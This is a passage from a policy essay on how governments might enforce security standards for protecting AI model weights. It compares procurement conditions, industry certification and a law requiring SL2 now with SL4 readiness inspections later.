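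Federal purchasing is easier to start with, and LawAI suggests making security standards a condition of grants and contracts. This works only on companies that want the government's business and are eligible for it. In 2026 the Defense Department was fighting in court to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which could shut the company out of defence work. A company that has lost its federal contracts has less reason to meet federal standards, even if its weights are among the most valuable to a spy.

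Industry certification would draw on the people who understand the systems best, and companies might be more willing to follow rules they helped write. It could work for SL2 and perhaps SL3, which many companies have commercial reasons to want. For the higher levels, companies would be tempted to set standards they could all meet cheaply.

Mitch and colleagues advise officials who expect AI to cause catastrophic harm to prefer government enforcement, and suggest that those who expect less harm might choose a lighter system. This advice is hard to follow when officials disagree, as they usually do before a hazard is known.

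Congress could make SL2 compulsory for large developers now and set the conditions under which SL4 would become compulsory later. The same law could create a small inspectorate to check each year whether companies could reach SL4 within six months. If no model ever needed SL4, the companies would have paid for plans and some early building work, and the government for a few dozen inspectors.
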